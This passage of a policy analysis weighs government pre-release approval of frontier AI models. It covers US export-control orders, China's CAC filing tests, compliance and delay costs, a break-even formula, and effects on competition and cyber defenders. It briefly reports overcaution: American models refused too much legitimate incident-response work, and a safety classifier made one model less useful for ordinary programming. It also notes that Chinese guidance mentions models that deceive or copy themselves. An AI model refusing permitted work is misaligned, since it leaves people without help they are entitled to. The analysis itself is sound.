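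The think tank also worries about political abuse. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic one. They could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a model says about politics. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already in court with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply chain risk after a dispute over military work.

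The evidence that politics drove the June order against Fable 5 is circumstantial. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration but still had to delay GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking ability in general. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It argues more convincingly that nobody outside the government can rule out a political motive, because the government published neither its standard nor its reasons.

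The administration argues that it has created no licence. The June order describes a collaboration with industry, and in its preamble the administration promises not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. On this view, the export controls were a separate response to a specific security problem, and the department removed them once Anthropic had dealt with it.

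Parts of this defence are reasonable. The senators accept that officials may have been responding to real security concerns. Officials acted within three days of the launch, and a slower process might have left a dangerous system on sale. But urgency doesn't explain why officials gave no reasons afterwards. Congress could let them act just as quickly and still require a written finding and a hearing, as the July FRONTIER Act would.

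The sudden changes also affected people outside the dispute. Chatham House notes that the European Union negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos, then lost the offer days later. Foreign safety institutes and cyber defenders were also shut out, though they were looking for the same flaws as the Americans. The senators warn that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available may choose a Chinese one.

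"De facto licensing" fairly describes June and early July, when two companies needed the government's agreement before they could sell their models widely. It is less clear whether the term still fits. There is no visible sign that the government gave permission for the November launches, and two cases in one summer are not much evidence of a standing system. But the government still has the power that made its June requests hard to refuse, and a company planning a launch has to allow for that.

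### What China requires

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. A provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this applies to most chatbots open to the public. The Measures have no compute threshold and exempt research and internal company use if the public has no access.

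Filing works much like approval, because officials test the service and can refuse to accept the filing. The company first assesses its own service and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. That office runs further tests and passes the application to the national office, which makes the final decision.

A technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, sets out the company's tests in unusual detail. A national standard with the same general approach took over in November 2025. The 2024 document has these minimum samples and pass marks:

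| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by keyword or software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
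| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The general questions cover 31 risks. Eight come under "core socialist values" and include inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging the country's image, and promoting terrorism or violence. The rest concern discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

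This is mainly a check on content, and much of it is political censorship. The document instructs companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware and biological or chemical weapons. But it has no test or pass mark for these abilities, so a model could meet every numerical requirement and still be very good at breaking into computers.

The pass marks would also be far too low for catastrophic risks. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable if the answers are rude or inaccurate. But if a model gave useful answers to one in ten requests for help with a pathogen, someone who asked ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one, assuming the attempts were independent.

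### What the Chinese system shows about speed and volume

The testing can be quick and fairly precise. If a person needs three minutes to judge each answer, the three question tests take 80 hours, or two weeks' work for one person. With 1,000 questions and a 90 per cent pass mark, a service that answers acceptably 88 per cent of the time has about a 3 per cent chance of passing, while one that does so 92 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance. American evaluators can't easily get the same precision in cybersecurity, where each task may take weeks to write and hours to run.

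The limit on refusals is worth copying because it stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything remotely sensitive. The American process has no known equivalent, and the classifier that satisfied the Commerce Department made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programming. In a more serious example from the senators' letter, a company that OpenAI's models had broken into used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused too much of the work.

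The CAC had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or nearly one every working day. The total passed 600 by November 2025, an average of about 30 a month over the previous ten months. That is about nine times the 40 covered models a year assumed earlier for an American authority. The CAC manages its larger volume by using simple tests and dividing the early work among provincial offices. Applications built on a model that has already passed need only register locally, and 105 did so in 2024.

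The Interim Measures set no deadline for the assessment, and Chinese practitioners commonly expect the whole process to take three to six months. A review system can handle many services and still take this long with each one. If 30 services entered each month and each took four months, about 120 would be under review at once. Companies that are refused may also not get a clear reason. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company failed at first without a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and passed on the second attempt after months of work.

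The CAC can move faster. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect and 49 days after the government published them. But officials may have begun some of the work earlier, and Baidu had been running its chatbot with a limited group of users since March.

Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier under this system, but that is weak evidence that requiring approval for every new model would be harmless. The filing requirement covers public services, so a developer can apparently publish a model's weights without filing. After a major update, TC260-003 requires the company to repeat its own assessment, which is much less demanding than a new government review. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025 and put the model in its chatbot the same day.

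## Counting the delays and the costs

A 30-day review of one frontier model would probably cost about $5 million in testing and paperwork. Making users wait a month for the model would cost far more, perhaps several hundred million dollars. Whether the review is worth these costs depends on how likely the model is to cause a disaster and how often a review would prevent one, and nobody knows either figure well.

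### Testing and paperwork

Forty staff-weeks of public evaluators' time would cost about $300,000 at CAISI's cost per technical employee. Computing is cheap too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites an AISI estimate that a long attempt at a simulated cyberattack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Ten attempts at each of 300 tasks would cost $255,000 even if every attempt ran that long.

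The developer's own work costs more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates this cost for general-purpose models under a strict draft of the Act. It assumes five extra staff on San Francisco salaries, working for three months on the smallest model and more than five months on the largest.

| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
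| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The shares are small partly because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, which brings the investment in the largest model to nearly €2 billion. Renting the same computing power costs about $140 million, and the €1.4 million total is about 1 per cent of that.

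A levy of $3.5 million per model, as in the earlier example, would pay for the public evaluators, their computing and the authority's other work. The developer's own testing and documents would add about €1 million, bringing the direct cost to roughly $5 million. The calculation below uses $10 million to cover a repair and a second round of tests.

### How far other estimates transfer

Some published estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one of up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Germany's Federal Statistical Office expected compliance for a high-risk system to cost about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. "High-risk" in the Act refers to uses such as screening job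 applicants, so these systems are usually much smaller than a frontier model. The sums in euros and dollars are therefore a better guide to the cost for frontier models than the percentage is. Seventeen per cent of a $1 billion training run would be $170 million, but the documents for such a model would not cost hundreds of times as much as those for a recruitment tool.

American estimates vary even more. President Biden's order led to a proposed rule that would have made developers report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Officials expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). At the $100.61 an hour that a California study used for lawyers, that is about $33,500 per company. The head of a payments company put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500, or 17 to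 24 times as much. Rinehart suspects that officials underestimate such costs, and he asked three chatbots for estimates, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. The chatbots' guesses are weak evidence of what companies would spend, but he makes a good point that agencies rarely check their estimates.

State figures are even less useful. California's study of its privacy rules estimated that a company's first risk assessment would take 120 hours and cost $6,768, but that assessment has little in common with testing whether a model can help with pathogens. For SB 53, an analysis by the California Legislature estimates the state's own costs and describes some of them, such as the cost of enforcing whistleblower protections, as "unknown but potentially significant".

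All these figures are for administrative work and leave out the cost of waiting for permission. They may also be out of date, because AI can now do part of the work. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile reports and watch for incidents, and argues that this should affect how legislators weigh the costs of regulation.

The evidence on how often existing rules delay models is better. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, 11 per cent of them were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. The longest delay for a leading model was the 71 days Europeans waited for the web version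 of Claude 3 Opus, though developers could use it through Anthropic's API from the start.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays, but the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules for these models. The delays also became less common over time, perhaps because regulators had clarified what the law required. This suggests an approval rule with published tests would cause fewer unplanned delays than a vague one, though it would add a planned delay for every model it covered.

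### Sales postponed and benefits lost

Developers make much of their money in the first few months after a release, before rivals catch up and prices fall. During the June restrictions, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that every week of delay cuts into this period (quoted in Willison, 2026).

A rule that delays every developer costs each of them much less than an order that delays only one. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day more than the one it replaces for the 120 days until competitors match it, or $1.2 billion in total. If officials hold up this company alone for 30 days, it loses $300 million. If the same review also holds up its rivals for 30 days, the company still earns the $1.2 billion, but 30 days later. It loses only the return on that money in the meantime, which is about $10 million at 10 per cent a year.

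Even the $300 million is mostly not a loss to society. Some customers would spend the money on a rival's model instead, and others would keep it. Society loses only the extra value people would have got from the better model.

To measure how much American adults value AI chatbots, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered each user a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all of them for a month. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50, but the median was about $11, so a minority of users account for most of the value. The total for American adults was $172 billion a year, while consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for such tools in 2025. Sales figures therefore greatly understate what users would lose without access. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the July 2026 total at $183 billion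 a year, or about $500 million a day.

That figure measures the loss of every chatbot, whereas a review delays one new model and leaves the old ones on sale. The growth of the total, $67 billion in the year to July 2026, is a better guide. If new models caused all of that growth and a review delayed every one of them by 30 days, American consumers would lose 30/365 of $67 billion, or about $5.5 billion a year. That is $7.6 million per day of delay for each model if the loss is spread over the 24 reviews a year in the queue example, or $37 million if it is spread over five major releases.

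The true figure could be lower, because some of the growth came from new users rather than better models. Between March and July the value per user fell slightly while the number of users rose. It could also be higher, because the surveys leave out the profits of businesses, users in other countries and any gains to science. The break-even calculation uses $20 million a day, which is within this range but could easily be several times too high or too low.

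Users would also wait longer for security fixes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws in roughly the first month. Keeping the model from everyone for 30 days would have delayed those discoveries by a month.

The cost of leaving a flaw open depends on whether attackers find it and use it. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (November 2026) counted 442 flaws published over seven months that Anthropic was credited with finding, two of which attackers had exploited. At that rate, leaving 10,000 flaws open for an extra month would add about 6.5 exploited flaws. If each did $10 million of damage, the cost would be about $65 million, or $2 million a day. This is a very rough estimate, because a rare attack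 can do far more damage than the average. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which spread partly through a known Windows flaw, did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

| Cost | Rough size for a 30-day review | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Public evaluators, computing and the authority's other work | $3.5 million | Developers, through a levy |
| Developer's own testing and documents | €1 million | Developer |
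| Sales postponed | $10 million to $300 million | Developer, while some rivals may gain |
| Benefits users go without | $230 million to $1.1 billion | Users |
| Security fixes delayed | $65 million, with a small chance of billions | Software owners and their customers |

### The break-even rule

A review is worth its cost if

p × q × H > D × v + C

Here p is the chance that the model would cause a disaster if nobody reviewed it, q is the chance that the review would prevent that disaster, and H is the harm in dollars. On the other side, D is the number of days of delay, v is the social value lost per day, and C is the direct cost. Postponed sales do not appear because v already includes what society loses.

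Suppose D is 30 days, v is $20 million, C is $10 million, H is $100 billion and q is 0.3. All five are assumptions. At $10 million a life, H corresponds to 10,000 deaths. Then:

- the delay costs 30 × $20 million = $600 million, and the direct cost brings this to $610 million;
- the review removes 0.3 × $100 billion = $30 billion of harm for each disaster that would otherwise happen;
- the break-even chance is $610 million ÷ $30 billion, or 2.0 per cent.

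A 10-day review that was just as effective would cost $210 million and break even at 0.7 per cent.

A 2 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster is high for an average release, so the rule favours screening models over delaying them all. In the earlier example, 4 of 40 models a year were dangerous. If each of those 4 has a 10 per cent chance of causing the disaster, the average chance across all 40 is 1 per cent, and making all of them wait 30 days costs more than it saves. But a third of the models that the screening test flags are dangerous, so their average chance is 3.3 per cent, and making only those models wait is worthwhile.

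### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Lower value | Break-even chance | Higher value | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of delay | 10 | 0.7% | 90 | 6.0% |
| Value lost per day | $8 million | 0.8% | $100 million | 10% |
| Direct cost | $1 million | 2.0% | $50 million | 2.2% |
| Chance that review prevents the harm | 0.1 | 6.1% | 0.6 | 1.0% |
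| Harm | $10 billion | 20% | $1 trillion | 0.2% |

Most published estimates measure only the direct cost, but waiting accounts for 98 per cent of the total in the main example. Delaying one model by one day costs as much as employing 57 technical staff at CAISI for a year, so on these assumptions, hiring enough evaluators to avoid a queue is well worth the expense.

The size of the harm, H, matters most. If H is $1 billion, the minimum damage in the U.S. House of Representatives bill of July, a 30-day review would cost $610 million and save at most $300 million, even if the disaster were certain. Such a review makes sense only for much larger harms, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack that disables a country's infrastructure.

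There is no record of AI disasters from which to estimate H or p. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Analysts would then at least be using the same scenarios, which would show where they disagree, though their prices could all be wrong.

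The chance that a review prevents the harm is also mostly guesswork, but it is easier to break into parts. Suppose the tests have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the danger, the repair or refusal that follows has a 70 per cent chance of holding, and there is a 50 per cent chance that attackers can't find a comparable model elsewhere in time. Multiplying these gives the review about a 30 per cent chance of preventing the harm. An authority could measure the first two chances by planting known dangers in test models and by paying people to attack repaired safeguards.

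D should include only the delay that the rule adds. Developers already test for weeks, and if 14 of the 30 days overlap with work they would have done anyway, the break-even chance falls to 1.1 per cent. The comparison should also count the delay that an approval law would prevent if it replaced sudden government orders like the June export controls.

The rule treats a 2 per cent chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $2 billion. Most people insure their homes because they don't think that way about large losses, and an equally cautious government would require reviews at a lower chance of disaster. On the other hand, v may leave out lives that a delayed model would have saved through medical research. There is no good estimate for either adjustment. Even Lorica, who thinks a catastrophe unlikely, considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

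### Does review protect large companies?

Fixed costs are easier for a large company to bear. By The Future Society's figures, the share of investment spent on compliance is about 19 times as large for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as for one trained with 10^26. This is why Anthropic's support for strict rules has made people suspicious. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that the company's June proposals would bring new accusations that it was trying to lock in its own dominance.

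Privacy law provides evidence that regulation can have this effect. A 2023 study by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, when EU privacy law took effect in May 2018. Websites serving EU residents cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent within a week, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent because websites were more likely to keep the biggest ones. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, although it persisted in advertising.

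The comparison is weaker for frontier models because so few small companies can build them. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and on current trends the largest single training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A direct cost of $10 million is 1 per cent of a $1 billion run and 7 per cent of a $140 million run. The larger share is noticeable but unlikely to keep a newcomer out.

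Delay is a bigger problem for a newcomer than for an established company. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses $20 million by waiting 30 days. An established company can keep selling its previous model while it waits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI tools, which may mean people can easily switch. If so, customers have little reason to wait for an unknown company.

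An authority could charge the levy in proportion to revenue and put a company's first model in a priority lane, which cut the average time from 30 days to 18 in the queue example. Approval might also help newcomers in one way. Lorica suggests that credible independent assessments could help business customers compare models, and a start-up needs such an assessment more than a well-known company does. These measures would reduce large companies' advantage but not remove it, so the threshold should still exclude models that are unlikely to be dangerous.

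### Does it hand the lead to China?

Closed models' lead over open-weight models is short enough for a one-month delay to matter. In July 2026, according to Commey, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In evaluations between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months. The two open-weight models whose running costs AISI compared, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese. A 30-day review would use up a quarter of a four-month lead, or a seventh of a seven-month lead.

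But the loss would happen only once. Suppose American companies release a new model every three months and Chinese developers match each one five months later. If a review then delays every American release by 30 days, the gap falls to four months and stays there, because a company can train its next model while officials review the current one. The gap might shrink by less than a month, since Chinese developers who distil American models would also have to wait for them.

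The developer also keeps all its chips during a review of a public release. Anthropic argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI. During a review, a company could do research with the computing power it had set aside for customers. The objection would be much stronger against requiring approval before training or internal use, because that would slow development itself. It would also be stronger if delays reduced revenue so much that companies invested less.

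Losing customers is a more immediate concern. During a delay, a foreign business can switch to a Chinese model and may not come back. The cheapest Chinese models cost very little. AISI estimated from advertised prices that the simulated attack that cost about $85 with Anthropic's models would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, a known wait of 30 days is easier to plan around than a sudden loss of access. GovAI suggests that American national security measures may now limit Europeans' access to frontier models more than European regulation does.

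The short gap also weakens the case for review in a way that supporters tend to overlook. If a comparable Chinese model will soon be available, refusing an American one prevents less harm. Suppose the disaster is equally likely on any day of the year after release, and attackers switch to the Chinese model as soon as it appears. The 50 per cent chance of finding no substitute in time then corresponds to a gap of six months. With other gaps, the break-even chance for a 30-day review changes as follows:

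| Gap before a comparable model appears | Chance that review prevents the harm | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.37 | 1.7% |
| 4 months | 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 3 months | 0.16 | 3.9% |

If the gap is shorter, reviews should therefore be quicker or cover fewer models, and what defenders do during the gap matters more.

### Does delay hurt defenders more than attackers?

Keeping a model off the market delays only people who can't get something similar another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distil the model or buy access through an intermediary, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software usually can't. Commey models the time each group takes to find a substitute as random, with a constant chance of finding one each day. Under these assumptions, restriction gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes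 faster than defenders do.

The size of the advantage depends on how long the restriction lasts. In Commey's main example, which uses illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute and defenders take about 17 months. After 30 days, 7.5 per cent of the attackers would have found one, compared with 5.6 per cent of the defenders. This gap is small, so the objection applies much more to long restrictions than to a one-month review. The objection is also strong if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, because the delay would then hold back only the defenders.

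The counter-argument is that a pause can help defenders if they get the model first. The restricted release of Mythos Preview was a large trial of this idea. During the trial, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. A release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

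Open-source software did much worse. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. In November, VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, with 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

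These numbers understate what the early access achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record covers only open-source software, so it omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products. In May, most of the findings had also not yet reached a maintainer, because people had to verify them first. But outsiders have to take the work missing from the public record largely on trust. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem and noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

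Company-owned and open-source software differ mainly in who repairs them, since a company can assign its own engineers, whereas an open-source project often depends on volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they controlled. Defensive work can therefore continue while the strongest model is delayed, because many known and findable flaws remain unpatched. NotPetya, for example, spread three months after Microsoft had published a fix for the Windows flaw it used.

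Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model's general release:

chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish repairs, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the early-access period, with time measured in years. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. At that speed, and with Commey's figure for attackers, a 30-day period gives defenders an 86 per cent chance of a head start. If repairs take about five months on average, as in Commey's main example, the chance is 18 per cent. Two weeks is probably too short an average for volunteers with a long backlog, and installing a patch everywhere takes longer than writing it.

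Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions and found that giving defenders early access and then publishing the weights was the best policy in 31 per cent of them. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 18 per cent, and publishing the weights immediately was best in the rest. These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose, and several of the underlying quantities have not been measured, including how long real attackers take to find a substitute.

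An approval rule can still make defenders more likely to get a head start by letting them use the model while officials review it. The authority could give maintainers of important software access on the day of filing and publish how many serious flaws they had fixed by the day of the decision. It should also pay for help with the repairs. At CAISI's staff costs, 100 engineers for a month would cost about $3 million, less than the assumed cost of a four-hour delay.
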